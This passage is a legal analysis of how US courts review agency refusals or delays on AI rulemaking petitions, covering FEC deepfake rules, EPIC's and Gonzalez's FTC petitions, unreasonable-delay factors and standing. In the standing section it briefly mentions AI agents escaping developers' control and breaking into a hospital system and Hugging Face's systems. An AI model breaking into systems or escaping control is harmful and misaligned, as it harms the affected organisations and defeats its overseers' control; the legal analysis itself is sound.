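This is probably Cooksey's best policy reason. Political speech has the strongest constitutional protection, and a ban on certain campaign videos would depend on their content, so courts would examine it very strictly. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment. The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, had warned the FEC that people might be afraid to joke because parody can be hard to tell from deception.

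Public Citizen replied that the Constitution does not protect fraud and that the Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements for election ads in Citizens United v. FEC (2010). It also argued that answering a lie, the usual remedy, works badly when voters believe they have seen the candidate speak. Cooksey argued that a ban would fail constitutional review because less restrictive alternatives exist, citing a passage of Citizens United that names disclosure as one. The petition came close to offering that alternative, because its proposed rule would have exempted any fake with a clear label. A label might still burden satire, but the Commission could have considered how to write an exception.

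### Whether the refusal would survive in court

Cooksey published his concurrence on the day of the vote, so lawyers did not invent it later. But it is hard to rely on under Chenery because he wrote it alone. Four other commissioners approved the notice without adopting his reasons, and the notice omits the reasons that he and his two colleagues had put in their draft. According to the Congressional Research Service, the discussion at the meeting suggested that a majority doubted the agency's authority to issue broader rules, but if so, the majority did not give that as its reason in writing.

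When the FEC deadlocks and dismisses an enforcement complaint, the D.C. Circuit treats the statements of the commissioners who voted against proceeding as the agency's reasons, because there are no others. On AI deepfakes, five commissioners agreed on a written explanation, so a court has no need to rely on individual statements.

If the notice's explanation was inadequate, a court therefore could not uphold the refusal based on expertise, evidence or policy concerns about speech, but it might uphold it because the Commission lacked authority. If a judge decided that section 30124 cannot cover Jones's video, the Commission would have had no power to adopt Public Citizen's reading, and the exception for decisions that the law requires could apply. Since Loper Bright, the judge would decide that question without deferring to Cooksey or to Public Citizen. But a court might prefer not to decide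 it, because the Commission presented the refusal as discretionary and reserved the question for later cases.

A court would probably uphold the notice even if it had to stand by itself. The Commission chose to proceed case by case instead of writing a rule, which agencies may usually do. It also made no factual claims, so a challenger could not do what Flyers Rights did and show that the evidence was missing. The best attack is that the Commission answered a question no one had raised. That argument would be stronger if the petition concerned physical danger, since Millett tied the duty to respond to a risk of death.

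Challengers generally have six years to sue under the APA, which for this refusal would run until September 2030. They could not use the Schumer ad, because the court would review the record from 2024. A new petition would let the petitioner present later evidence to the Commission and ask how its case-by-case approach has worked. By May 2025, departures had left the FEC with fewer than the four members it needs to act. Without four members, it cannot open an investigation or write a rule, so its promise to apply the law in individual cases means little until it has enough members again.

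### McKinney v. Collins

A petition in a veterans' case gave the Supreme Court a chance to tighten review of refusals like the FEC's. Fed Circuit Blog's *McKinney v. Collins* reproduces the question presented. The lawyers argued that the right to petition for a rule is "illusory," because an agency can leave a request unanswered for years and then deny it for reasons that don't address its point. They asked the Court to overrule the "extremely limited" and "highly deferential" standard from *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The Court refused to hear the case on June 1, 2026.

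When a court declines to hear a case, it does not endorse the lower court's decision, but it leaves the deferential standard of review in place for anyone who challenges an agency's denial of a petition for AI rules. The complaint in McKinney is overstated, since the horse association and Flyers Rights both won under that standard. But it is right that challengers rarely win and may gain little when they do.

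### A checklist for drafters and critics

Someone drafting a denial should:

- Describe the request in terms the petitioner would accept, and then answer it. If the agency wants to leave a question for later cases, it should identify the question and explain why a case will help.
- Put every reason the agency may need in the text it formally adopts. A member's separate statement, a speech or a later affidavit will probably not count.
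- Respond to the petition's best evidence, above all where it concerns death or serious injury.
- Open each study before citing it, to confirm that it examined the point in dispute. Confidential tests need at least a public summary and a sealed copy for the court.
- Explain any conflict with the agency's earlier statements, drafts or enforcement cases.
- Say what would change the decision if the refusal is only for "this time."

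Someone criticizing a denial should:

- Find the sentence that answers the petition's main question. If the nearest one is a general truth that nobody disputed, lead with that.
- Cross out every reason that appears only outside the official text, and see whether what remains supports the result.
- Check the date of each reason. An agency that is still giving industry a chance after several years may have the same problem as the Agriculture Department.
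- Separate claims of fact and law from choices about priorities, and spend most of the argument on the facts and the law.
- Use evidence that appeared after the denial in a new petition, with a specific example that the agency would find awkward to leave unanswered.

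## Acting on silence: claims of unreasonable delay

If an agency never answers a petition, it gives no reasons that the petitioner can challenge. The petitioner can still sue over unreasonable delay under sections 555(b) and 706(1) of the APA. But a court that finds the delay unreasonable usually orders the agency only to decide, and the agency may then deny the petition.

In 2015, after waiting more than eight years, environmental groups persuaded the Ninth Circuit to order the EPA to act on their petition to ban chlorpyrifos, a pesticide linked to developmental problems in children. The EPA eventually complied by denying the petition. Opponents of the pesticide then filed objections with the agency, and in 2019 they needed another court order (reproduced on FindLaw) to make the EPA rule on them.

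Courts occasionally do more than order an agency to decide. In 1980, broadcasters asked the FCC to drop two rules that made stations offer airtime to people they had attacked and to candidates they had opposed. Two decades later, the D.C. Circuit (2000) ordered the agency to repeal both. But the court had already told the FCC to justify the rules better, and the FCC had not done so. A petitioner who has simply received no answer should expect, at most, an order that the agency decide.

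### How to bring the claim

The leading case on delay began in 1979, when consumer groups asked the FCC to decide whether AT&T had earned more than the permitted return on interstate calls and, if so, to compensate customers. The FCC opened an inquiry, collected comments by the end of that year, and then did nothing for almost five years.

The groups went straight to the D.C. Circuit. In *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (TRAC), Judge Edwards (1984) held that this was the right court. If a statute assigns review of an agency's final decisions to a court of appeals, only that court can hear a claim that the agency is taking too long. Otherwise an agency could keep a case from that court by never deciding it. The petitioner asks the court for a writ of mandamus, an order to carry out a legal duty. If no statute assigns review to a court of appeals, the petitioner normally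 sues in a federal district court under the APA.

The right court is less clear for an AI petition to the FTC. The FTC Act sends challenges to a finished section 18 rule to a court of appeals, but it does not mention petitions the agency has denied or ignored. Under TRAC, a court could reason that a suit to force a decision on a rule affects the court of appeals' later power to review that rule. A cautious petitioner would file in the court of appeals and ask it to transfer the case if it is the wrong court, as federal law allows.

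Some statutes require the petitioner to notify the agency before suing. The Clean Air Act requires 180 days' notice before a suit over unreasonable delay, and it sends those suits to district court despite the general rule in TRAC. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires 60 days' notice before a suit to enforce a mandatory duty. Neither the APA nor the FTC Act requires notice, but a letter asking the agency for a decision date is still worthwhile, because if the agency gives a date and misses it, the petitioner has much better evidence of unreasonable delay.

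The petitioner also has to identify a duty, because Norton limits these claims to specific steps that the law requires. An agency has to answer a petition, but it usually does not have to write the requested rule unless a statute requires it or, in the Ninth Circuit's view, the agency has granted the petition.

### The six TRAC factors

Edwards drew six considerations from earlier cases, while admitting that the resulting standard was "hardly ironclad."

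1. Rule of reason. The agency's timing must be reasonable. Petitioners count the years and list every date the agency has missed, while agencies describe the work they have done and offer a new date. Courts usually give this factor the most weight.
2. Congress's timetable. A deadline or other sign of urgency in the statute helps define what is reasonable. In a case about lead paint, Earthjustice's brief relied on Congress's stated wish to eliminate lead hazards "expeditiously." An agency can use this factor too, if Congress has given it more time.
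3. Health and welfare. Courts tolerate less delay when people's health is at stake than in economic regulation. Petitioners therefore quote the agency's own findings of risk, and the agency may reply that those findings are preliminary.
4. Competing priorities. The agency names the more important work that an order would interrupt. The petitioner argues that answering would take few resources or that the other work matters less.
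5. Interests harmed by the delay. The petitioner shows who is losing what in the meantime. This often overlaps with the argument about health.
6. Bad faith. The petitioner does not have to prove any. An agency therefore gains little by showing that it meant well.

Edwards did not apply these factors to the FCC, because the agency had promised to decide both disputes in the case. But the FCC had missed its own earlier dates, so the court kept the case open. It ordered the agency to say within 30 days when it expected to finish, and then to report on its progress every 60 days. A petitioner who doubts that a court would impose a deadline can ask for this milder order instead.

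### How long is too long

The D.C. Circuit has said that a reasonable time for an agency to act is typically "weeks or months, not years," but courts rarely order an agency to act after only two or three years. The table compares some of the main cases.

| Case | Time waited | What was at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC (1984) | Almost 5 years on the older of two disputes | Alleged telephone overcharges | Progress reports |
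| In re Barr Laboratories (1991) | Longer than a 180-day legal deadline | Approval of generic drugs | No order |
| In re A Community Voice (2017) | 8 years | Lead poisoning in children | Proposed rule in 90 days, final rule a year later |
| In re NRDC (2020) | More than 10 years | Children's exposure to a pesticide on pets | Answer within 90 days |
| In re Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (2020) | About 20 years | Noise from flights over national parks | A schedule for finishing within two years |
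| In re Pesticide Action Network North America (2026) | 4 years | Farmworkers' and neighbors' exposure to pesticides | No order yet |

#### Lead paint

In 2009, health and environmental groups petitioned the EPA to tighten its limits on lead in paint and household dust. The EPA granted the petition within three months, but promised only to begin "an appropriate proceeding." It did some research and then stopped. After the groups sued in 2016, it estimated that it might propose a rule in 2021 and finish it in 2023.

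The EPA argued in *In re A Community Voice* (2017) that it had kept its promise by starting work. Judge Schroeder rejected this because the groups had asked for a rule, not a proceeding. She reasoned that if granting a petition ended an agency's duty, the agency could avoid judicial review by granting petitions and then doing nothing. She also found a duty in the lead-paint laws. The EPA did not dispute that its limits failed to protect children, so all the factors that mattered favored the groups.

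Judge N. Randy Smith dissented. He pointed out that under the statute the EPA "may" amend its limits, and argued that the court could not hold the agency to more than it had agreed to do. He added that if the groups disliked the EPA's vague reply, they could have challenged it in 2009 or filed another petition. Smith has the better argument about the word "may," but his suggestion would not have helped the groups much, because they had little reason to challenge a letter in which the EPA said it was granting their request.

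Sunstein, who co-wrote *The Law of "Not Now"*, welcomed the ruling in a BloombergQuint column in January 2018. He thought courts were usually right to let agencies set their own priorities, but that the EPA had weakened its position by admitting the danger and then asking for years instead of months. The EPA issued a rule in 2019. *A Community Voice v. EPA* (Schroeder, 2021) recounts that two years later the agency's opponents were back in the same court to challenge the rule, and the court sent it back to the EPA.

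#### The pet-collar pesticide

In April 2009, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) petitioned the EPA to ban the pesticide TCVP in pet products, including flea collars. It cited a study showing that people absorb the chemical by touching treated pets. The EPA said nothing for almost five years. NRDC sued in 2014, and seven months later the EPA denied the petition, which ended that case. When NRDC challenged the denial, the EPA asked the court to return the matter so that it could reconsider, and promised an answer within 90 days of a new risk assessment.

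In its new assessment, in December 2016, the EPA found that the collars posed a risk to children, but it still didn't answer. It wanted more data on whether the collars released the pesticide as liquid or dust, although it had concluded in the assessment that the risk was of concern either way. It didn't order the manufacturer to produce the data until 2019, five days after NRDC sued again.

Judge Gould (2020), in *In re Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, described a pattern of the EPA acting only when outsiders forced it to. The factors on health, priorities and the interests at stake also favored an order, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Orders EPA to Rule on NRDC Petition*. The court gave the EPA 90 days to answer the petition. The EPA could still have denied it, and NRDC would then have had to challenge the denial separately.

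#### Cases without a health emergency

The park case shows that a petitioner can win even when the delay does not endanger health. A 2000 statute required the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Park Service to regulate sightseeing flights over national parks, with a target of two years for each application. By 2020, the agencies had finished hardly any of the work. Because the delay was so much longer than the target, the D.C. Circuit ordered them to produce a plan to finish the work.

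A health risk does not guarantee that a court will order an agency to act. In *Oil, Chem., & Atomic Workers Int'l Union v. Zegeer* (1985), the D.C. Circuit found no unreasonable delay in a rulemaking to protect miners from radioactive gas, according to ELR's summary.

#### The 2026 pesticide ruling

In November 2021, farmworker and environmental groups asked the EPA to act on a group of related pesticides. They sought a court order in June 2025. In *In re Pesticide Action Network North America* (2026), an unpublished decision issued on April 27, the Ninth Circuit refused, saying that a four-year delay was shorter than those it had generally found unreasonable. Congress had also extended a related deadline for reviewing pesticides to October 1, 2026, which the court thought weighed heavily against intervening earlier.

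The breadth of the petition hurt the groups' case. Thirteen pesticides were still at issue, and at oral argument the groups conceded that three were a lower priority. The court could not say that the health risk justified an order on all thirteen, and it was unwilling to choose among them.

But the EPA's victory may be temporary. The agency admitted that it would not finish its review of any of the thirteen by the October deadline, and it gave no date for some of them. The court warned that the balance would change if the EPA still had no timetable for the most dangerous ones after the deadline, and it invited the groups to file again. Someone with a broad AI petition could avoid the same problem by asking the court for a decision on the most serious part first.

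### EPIC's petition on commercial AI

EPIC filed its *Petition for Rulemaking Concerning Use of Artificial Intelligence in Commerce* on February 3, 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. EPIC asked the FTC to use section 18 to define and prevent harms to consumers. The petition's examples included HireVue, whose software scored job applicants on their voices and appearance, and Clearview AI, which built a facial-recognition tool from billions of photos collected without consent.

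The FTC does not appear to have answered EPIC's petition. EPIC's page on the petition still recorded no reply in August 2026. The FTC's list of petitions does not include it, but this is weak evidence, because in February 2026 the list also omitted Gonzalez's petition, which the agency had already published for comment.

#### Whether the 2022 inquiry was an answer

The FTC could argue that it answered EPIC in August 2022, when it published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on commercial surveillance and data security. The agency asked for comments on automated decision-making, among many other subjects. EPIC had asked it to "immediately initiate a rulemaking," and under section 18 an advance notice is the first formal step toward a rule. The FTC apparently never followed the notice with a proposed rule.

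The inquiry probably does not count as an answer. In TRAC, the FCC had also responded to a petition by asking for comments, and the D.C. Circuit still treated the matter as undecided five years later. The FTC's treatment of other petitions also supports this conclusion. Accountable Tech, an advocacy group, petitioned in 2021 for a ban on surveillance advertising, which is much closer to the subject of the inquiry, but the FTC's list shows no order granting or denying that petition. The list does show orders on two others from late 2021. The FTC denied one and granted the other on November 13, 2023, so it evidently does issue formal answers to petitions.

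Even if the inquiry granted EPIC's request, Schroeder's reasoning would require the FTC to finish what it had started. Under Smith's view, beginning the inquiry might have been enough. EPIC is based in Washington, so the case would probably go to the D.C. Circuit, which would not have to follow either judge.

#### Applying the factors

By the end of 2026, EPIC will have waited almost seven years. That is longer than the six years the D.C. Circuit has called "nothing less than egregious," so the most important factor favors EPIC. The FTC Act sets no deadline for answering, so the second factor adds little.

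The third and fifth factors are less clear. Losing a job or an apartment because of faulty software can seriously affect someone's welfare, but a court may see EPIC's petition as economic regulation. EPIC also lacks agency admissions like the EPA's about lead and TCVP. It can quote a January 2020 speech in which Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter called it "imperative" for the FTC to protect consumers from algorithmic harm, but one commissioner's speech is not an agency finding.

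The FTC could argue that its enforcement cases and its work on children's privacy took priority. That would be a good reason not to write a broad AI rule, but it would hardly justify leaving a petition unanswered for almost seven years. The bureau director's "no appetite" remark would not help the FTC here either.

EPIC would therefore have a reasonable chance of getting a court order requiring the Commission to answer its petition. It does not appear to have sued, perhaps because the current Commission would probably deny the petition. As long as the petition is undecided, a later Commission can still grant it.

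The petition's age is also a weakness. To show that the problem was widespread, EPIC cited an estimate that 37 percent of businesses used AI. The FTC could reply that the figure is out of date and, more importantly, that using AI is not in itself unfair. A new petition could describe today's practices and their harms, but EPIC would have to start waiting again. EPIC could instead add new evidence to the old petition and ask for a decision by a certain date, although the FTC might argue that the new evidence made the petition a new request.

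### Gonzalez's petition and the FTC's procedure

The FTC changed its petition procedure after EPIC filed. The FTC's *Procedures for Responding to Petitions for Rulemaking* (2021) took effect that October and works as follows:

1. The petitioner explains how the rule would affect their interests, supplies its text, and gives the facts and legal arguments, including any unfavorable information they know of.
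2. If the petition meets these requirements, the FTC gives it a docket number and tells the petitioner whom to contact.
3. The FTC publishes a notice and takes comments for 30 days.
4. The Commission grants or denies the petition, in whole or in part. If it grants it, it publishes a rulemaking notice and sends the petitioner a copy. If it finds the petition insufficient, it announces that decision and may let the petitioner send more data.

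The procedure sets no deadline for the last step. It also lets the Commission formally defer action by denying or dismissing a petition as "premature." If the Commission did this with an AI petition, it would still have to explain what it was waiting for.

The FCC adopted a goal of acting on rulemaking petitions within 180 days whenever possible but declined to make it binding. In January 2025, a group called the Central Office of Reform and Efficiency petitioned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to set clear timelines for answering petitions. More than a year later, the FTC's petition list still showed no decision.

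Gonzalez dated his petition November 28, 2025, and the FTC recorded it as filed on January 20, 2026. He wants a rule requiring companies to disclose when they use AI to set prices, decide who is eligible for a service, or sort products, and when they use outside data to predict what a customer will buy. The rule would cover systems designed mainly to increase revenue, sales, or time on a site, but exempt those that detect fraud or manage credit risk.

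The petition received eight comments before the period closed on February 23, and its Federal Register page showed no decision in mid-July. No later decision is known. Readers can check its status under docket number FTC-2026-0034, which distinguishes it from Gonzalez's petition on auto financing, also before the agency.

A delay claim would almost certainly fail now. Gonzalez has waited less than a year, while the FTC took almost two years to decide each of the two petitions from late 2021. He also describes mainly economic harm, and the FTC is preparing a study of personalized pricing. A court would probably let the agency see some results before requiring a decision.

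Gonzalez could use the time to improve his evidence. In his main example, which is invented, a worried mother pays $850 for a generator that her neighbor can buy for $650. The example illustrates the problem clearly but does not show that companies do this, let alone that the practice is widespread. If he forced a quick answer, the FTC could easily deny the petition for lack of evidence.

### Whether AI's speed should shorten the wait

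EPIC cited "the rapid pace of AI development" as a reason for the FTC to start immediately, and the same fact could support a claim of unreasonable delay. After six years, a petition about AI may describe products that companies no longer sell, whereas one about pesticides still describes the problem fairly well. If so, the agency has in effect refused the AI request without giving a reason.

An older FCC case supports this argument. In MCI v. FCC (1980), which Edwards discussed in TRAC, the D.C. Circuit found a four-year delay unreasonable, partly because telephone rates that might be unlawful had become accepted in the meantime. Similarly, if companies build their businesses around an AI practice while the FTC considers a petition, a later rule will cost more and meet more resistance.

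But rapid change can also justify taking longer. An agency may need time to understand a new kind of system, and a hasty answer could be out of date within months. No court appears to have shortened the reasonable period just because a technology was changing fast. The TRAC factors do not mention technological change either, so a petitioner would do better to show how the delay is harming people. In the earlier worked example, this means showing that a large share of the harm is becoming irreversible. That would be easier to show for copied model weights than for a pricing practice that the FTC could stop later.

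The agency's best defense is In re Barr Laboratories. Barr, a generic drug maker, complained that the FDA was missing its 180-day deadline for deciding applications. The court agreed that the FDA was breaking the law but refused to order it to act, because an order would have moved Barr's applications ahead of other companies' without making the agency any faster overall.

This reply works well when many similar applications are waiting for the same staff. It is weaker for petitions to the FTC, whose list contains only 50 entries going back to at least 2003, some of them requests for investigations. Answering one more petition would not delay many others. Writing a rule under section 18, however, can occupy staff for years and might displace work that protects more people.

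A petitioner can therefore answer the objection by asking only for a decision by a fixed date. The FTC could comply by issuing a denial of a few pages, and it would have trouble arguing that it could not spare the staff to write one.

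## Going to court: standing, remedies and what a win brings

Federal courts hear a challenge to an agency's refusal to regulate only from someone whom the refusal has injured or is about to injure, so an agency that refuses for an unlawful reason may never have to defend its decision in court. This requirement, called standing, comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies." It also applies to claims of unreasonable delay. Anyone may petition an agency for a rule on AI, but having a petition denied does not by itself count as an injury.

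Standing is especially hard to show for diffuse harm, which comes from many sources or falls on many people. When thousands of sources each add a little, a plaintiff will struggle to prove that a rule on one of them would have spared a particular person. When everyone would suffer alike, judges may decide that the complaint belongs with Congress. When an AI pricing system overcharges millions of shoppers by a few dollars each, every shopper is injured but has little reason to pay a lawyer.

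### Injury, causation and redressability

A plaintiff has to show three things:

- Injury. The harm is concrete, affects the plaintiff personally, and has either happened or is imminent.
- Causation. The harm is fairly traceable to what the defendant did or failed to do.
- Redressability. A ruling for the plaintiff would probably reduce or repair the harm.

In Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992), the Supreme Court said that standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish when the plaintiff complains about the government's treatment of someone else. Most challenges to inaction on AI would have this problem. If the FTC refused to write a rule on AI safety claims, any misleading claims would come from AI companies, so a plaintiff would have to show how those companies would have behaved under the rule.

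Challengers usually support each of these points with sworn statements from experts and from the people affected. Only one challenger in a joint case needs standing, so it helps a coalition to find the member with the clearest injury.

### How Massachusetts met the test

In 2005, the D.C. Circuit judges hearing the greenhouse-gas case, *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency*, disagreed about whether any of the challengers had standing. Judge Sentelle reasoned that global warming might be "harmful to humanity at large," but that the challengers had shown no harm particular to themselves. He thought they should take their complaint to Congress or the President.

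Judge Tatel answered that the loss of its own coastal land was an injury particular to Massachusetts. Maine might lose land too, but that would be a different injury. An engineering professor had estimated that if the sea rose by 30 centimeters, the Boston area would flood once every 10 years to a height it then reached once every 100. A climate scientist put American transportation's share of the world's fossil-fuel emissions at about 7 percent. The EPA had offered no evidence against either estimate.

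In 2007 the Supreme Court found that Massachusetts had standing. As evidence of injury, it noted that sea levels had risen 10 to 20 centimeters over the twentieth century and had begun to cover coastal land, much of which the state owned. Repairs alone could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The state's injury counted even though other places were suffering too.

On causation, the EPA accepted that human emissions were warming the planet, but argued that American cars contributed too little to matter and that growth in China and India would cancel any reduction. The Court replied that agencies generally work on massive problems a step at a time. A cut in American emissions would slow the global increase whatever other countries did, and that was enough for redressability. If challengers had to show that a rule would solve the whole problem, almost nobody could sue over an agency's refusal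 to take a first step.

Massachusetts also had two advantages that an AI plaintiff might lack. It was a state, and the Court gave weight to the powers that states surrender to the federal government, such as negotiating treaties on emissions. The Clean Air Act gave it a specific right to challenge the EPA's denial, and a plaintiff with such a right does not have to meet all the usual standards for immediacy and redressability. A petitioner on AI could cite the APA's general rights to petition and sue, but a court might give them less weight.

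Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the Clean Air Act's review provision gave states no special rights. He also thought the connection between new American cars and a stretch of the Massachusetts coast was too speculative.

Later justices have been less receptive to suits by states. In United States v. Texas (2023), the Court held that two states could not challenge federal priorities for arresting immigrants, even though the policy cost them money. Justice Gorsuch and two colleagues suggested that lower courts stop giving states special treatment on standing. Myers and Smith (2024), in *"Special Solicitude" or "Special Hostility?"*, ask whether states now face hostility instead. But the majority in Texas distinguished Massachusetts v. EPA as a case about a rulemaking petition, not enforcement, so states that petition for an AI rule can still rely on Massachusetts.

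### Harm that has not happened yet

Plaintiffs who worry about advanced AI often cannot point to damage that has already happened, such as a flooded coast, so they have to argue that a risk of future harm is itself an injury. Courts only sometimes accept that argument.

#### A risk of 1 in 200,000

The most helpful precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The EPA had allowed 16.8 million pounds of new production and consumption of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. This damage lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which can cause skin cancer. An expert for NRDC predicted more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

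The court at first dismissed the case because it considered each member's risk in any one year trivial. On rehearing, the EPA's own expert, who had built the model that both sides used, advised that lifetime risk was a better measure. The pesticide industry put a person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the EPA's decision at about 1 in 200,000, and the EPA at 1 in 129,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so Judge Randolph inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer, which was enough for standing.

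The choice of unit mattered a lot. A lifetime risk of 1 in 200,000, spread evenly over 80 years, is 1 in 16 million a year. The size of the group mattered too. If half a million people each face that lifetime risk independently, the chance that at least one of them gets cancer is about 92 percent, or about 98 percent using the EPA's figure.

The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether any measurable increase in the risk of serious illness is enough for standing, a question that divided other courts of appeals. NRDC still lost the case because it relied on agreements among the parties to an ozone treaty, and American courts could not enforce those agreements.

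The D.C. Circuit soon became stricter. In Public Citizen v. NHTSA (2007), which concerned a standard for tire-pressure warnings, then-Judge Kavanaugh required both a substantial increase in the risk of harm and a substantial probability of harm given that increase. The court later found that Public Citizen had not met this test. In Summers v. Earth Island Institute (2009), the Supreme Court refused to assume, based on statistical likelihood alone, that a rule on forest projects would affect some of the Sierra Club's 700,000 members. An organization has to name an affected member unless the action affects all its members. NRDC's victory on standing probably survives Summers, because ozone thinning affects everyone.

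#### Clapper and the mifepristone case

In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a law that allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad. They feared that the government would overhear their conversations with sources and clients. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a future injury must be "certainly impending." The injury they feared depended on a series of guesses, including that the government would target their contacts, use this law rather than another, get a special court's approval, and succeed in intercepting the communications.

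Some of the plaintiffs had flown abroad to talk in person, but the Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is too uncertain. Justice Breyer dissented, citing the methyl bromide case among several in which lower courts had accepted an increased risk as an injury (the passage is reproduced in Go Syfert's *Nat Resrc Def Cncl v. EPA*). The majority did not overrule those cases and acknowledged in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead.

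In FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), doctors who opposed abortion and did not prescribe mifepristone sought tighter limits on the drug. They argued that looser rules would send them more patients needing emergency care for complications, which would take time from other patients and might force them to act against their consciences. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for a unanimous Court, found these harms too speculative and remote to give them standing. Federal law already protected doctors who refused to take part in abortions, and the doctors' theory would have let almost any physician challenge a safety decision that might lead to more patients.

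The medical associations also claimed an injury of their own, because they had spent money studying the drug and campaigning against the FDA's decisions. Kavanaugh replied that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing." This matters for AI policy groups, whose main cost from an agency's inaction is often what they spend on research and advocacy in response.

These cases differ mainly in how the agency's decision would lead to harm. In the methyl bromide case, the harm would come through chemical and biological processes that the government's own expert had modeled. In Clapper and the mifepristone case, it depended on a series of choices by other people. Most AI risks also depend on what developers and users choose to do, so a court is more likely to compare them with the surveillance in Clapper than with the ozone depletion in the methyl bromide case.

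### Three plaintiffs in an AI case

| Plaintiff | Possible injury | Main difficulty | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state | Damage to its own property or computer systems | Showing that the rule would have reduced the damage | Good, if the loss is direct and well documented |
| A person impersonated by AI | Damage to reputation, income or a campaign | Showing that it will probably happen again and that the person responsible would obey a rule | Good against a known rival, poor against anonymous fakes |
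| Someone who fears a catastrophe | A share in a risk that everyone faces | Showing that the risk is personal and probable enough | Poor |

#### A state

A state generally cannot sue the federal government just to protect its residents, so it would need to show a loss of its own. The closest equivalent to the lost coastline in Massachusetts v. EPA might be a state hospital system that an AI agent had broken into. The state could document the repairs, have an expert explain how such agents escape their developers' control, and argue that a containment rule would make another attack less likely. General costs, such as extra spending on fraud investigations, are weaker evidence of injury after United States v. Texas.

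States might gain another argument if Congress overrode their AI laws. Massachusetts could say that it depended on the EPA because the federal government had taken over some of its powers to deal with emissions, and a state that could no longer regulate AI could say much the same. While states remain free to legislate, an agency can reply that they can protect their own residents.

#### A person whom someone has impersonated

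Damage to reputation counts as an injury. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that they could sue for damages only if the bureau had sent their reports to businesses. A deepfake that voters or customers have watched should therefore count as an injury, but one that its maker never released probably would not.

A person who wants a rule seeks protection from future harm, and a past injury alone does not show that such harm is likely. In City of Los Angeles v. Lyons (1983), a man whom police had choked could not obtain an order against chokeholds because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again.

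Candidate Smith, from Public Citizen's example about a fake video, would have a good case during the campaign if Candidate Jones had already posted one fake and was preparing more. Smith could identify Jones as the person responsible, and an FEC rule would bind Jones, who would have reason to obey it. The injury is just as real for an actor whose face keeps appearing in anonymous scams. But the people making the scams already ignore the law, so the actor would do better to ask for a rule on the companies that supply the software or host the ads.

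#### Someone who fears a catastrophe

The methyl bromide case seems at first to help this plaintiff. If an AI catastrophe had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would harm everyone, each person's risk would be 200 times the lower figure the court accepted.

But a group could not use its size to prove an injury as NRDC did. People get skin cancer independently of one another, so in a large enough group, some members are almost certain to get it. A catastrophe would harm all the members or none, so the chance that at least one suffers is still 1 in 1,000 even with half a million members. A court that demands a substantial probability may find that too low.

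The figure of 1 in 1,000 is also invented, and a real plaintiff would have trouble replacing it with a real estimate. NRDC could use a model that the EPA's own expert had built. No model of loss of control has that kind of acceptance, and estimates differ so much that an agency could easily find an expert who thought the risk negligible. Judge Sentelle's objection also applies, since a danger to all humanity gives no plaintiff a special claim.

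Plaintiffs who feared a disaster have sometimes established standing by proving a smaller injury. In Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group (1978), people who lived near planned nuclear plants challenged a federal cap on liability for accidents. The Supreme Court found standing because the plants would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation. It did not have to decide whether fear of a major accident was enough, and it rejected the challenge on the merits.

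Someone who lives beside a data center could similarly complain of noise or dirty air. That injury could support standing only if the requested rule would keep the data center from running, and a rule on safety testing probably would not. Hugging Face would be a better plaintiff, because AI agents have already broken into its systems. If it could show that developers were still running dangerous tests without proper containment, it could plausibly claim both a past injury and a substantial risk of another. A group worried about catastrophe may do best to help a plaintiff like this, who has a smaller injury but needs the same rule.

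### What a court can order

When a court finds an agency's explanation inadequate, it usually remands the matter for the agency to decide again. In the horse-soring case, Judge Williams let the Agriculture Department either explain its refusal properly or start a new rulemaking. The department refused again, which it could lawfully do.

A challenger can have standing even if the agency might refuse again. In FEC v. Akins (1998), voters complained that the FEC had wrongly excused a lobbying group from disclosing its finances. The Supreme Court held that they could sue even though the FEC might lawfully reach the same result on remand for a different reason. People who want information about AI can also cite Akins, because the Court treated the missing disclosures as an injury. But the voters argued that an existing statute already required those disclosures. Someone who asks an agency to create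 a new reporting duty has not been denied information that the law already entitles them to.

Courts order an agency to regulate only in rare cases, normally when a statute requires the rule and the agency has nothing left to decide. In Massachusetts v. EPA, the EPA still had to decide whether to make a finding of danger. No AI statute with ordinary judicial review currently makes a rule mandatory in this way, so a remand is probably the most an AI petitioner can expect.

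A challenger can gain more by contesting a repeal than by contesting the denial of a petition. Setting aside a repeal normally restores the old rule, whereas setting aside a denial only sends the petition back to the agency. But courts sometimes leave a flawed decision in place while the agency fixes it, especially if undoing it would cause disruption.

### What the 2007 win produced

The Supreme Court's decision did not by itself lead to limits on car emissions. In December 2007, EPA staff emailed the White House a draft finding that greenhouse gases endangered the public, and officials there declined to open the email. Massachusetts and its allies returned to the D.C. Circuit in 2008 to ask for a deadline, and the court refused.

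The result changed after the 2008 election. In December 2009, the EPA under President Obama formally found that greenhouse gases from vehicles contribute to a danger to public health and welfare (the "endangerment finding"). It issued the first greenhouse-gas standards for cars in May 2010, more than ten years after the petition.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the decision. The EPA later relied on the finding when it regulated carbon dioxide from power plants and methane from oil and gas facilities, according to *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), an analysis for Harvard Law School's environmental law program.

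The remand stopped the EPA from using its 2003 reasons to close the matter and kept the issue open for a president who wanted to act. Someone who won a remand against the FTC in 2027 might likewise have to wait for a new Commission willing to act.

A new administration can also repeal a rule. On February 12, 2026, the EPA rescinded the endangerment finding and repealed all its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles.

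### The arguments for the rescission

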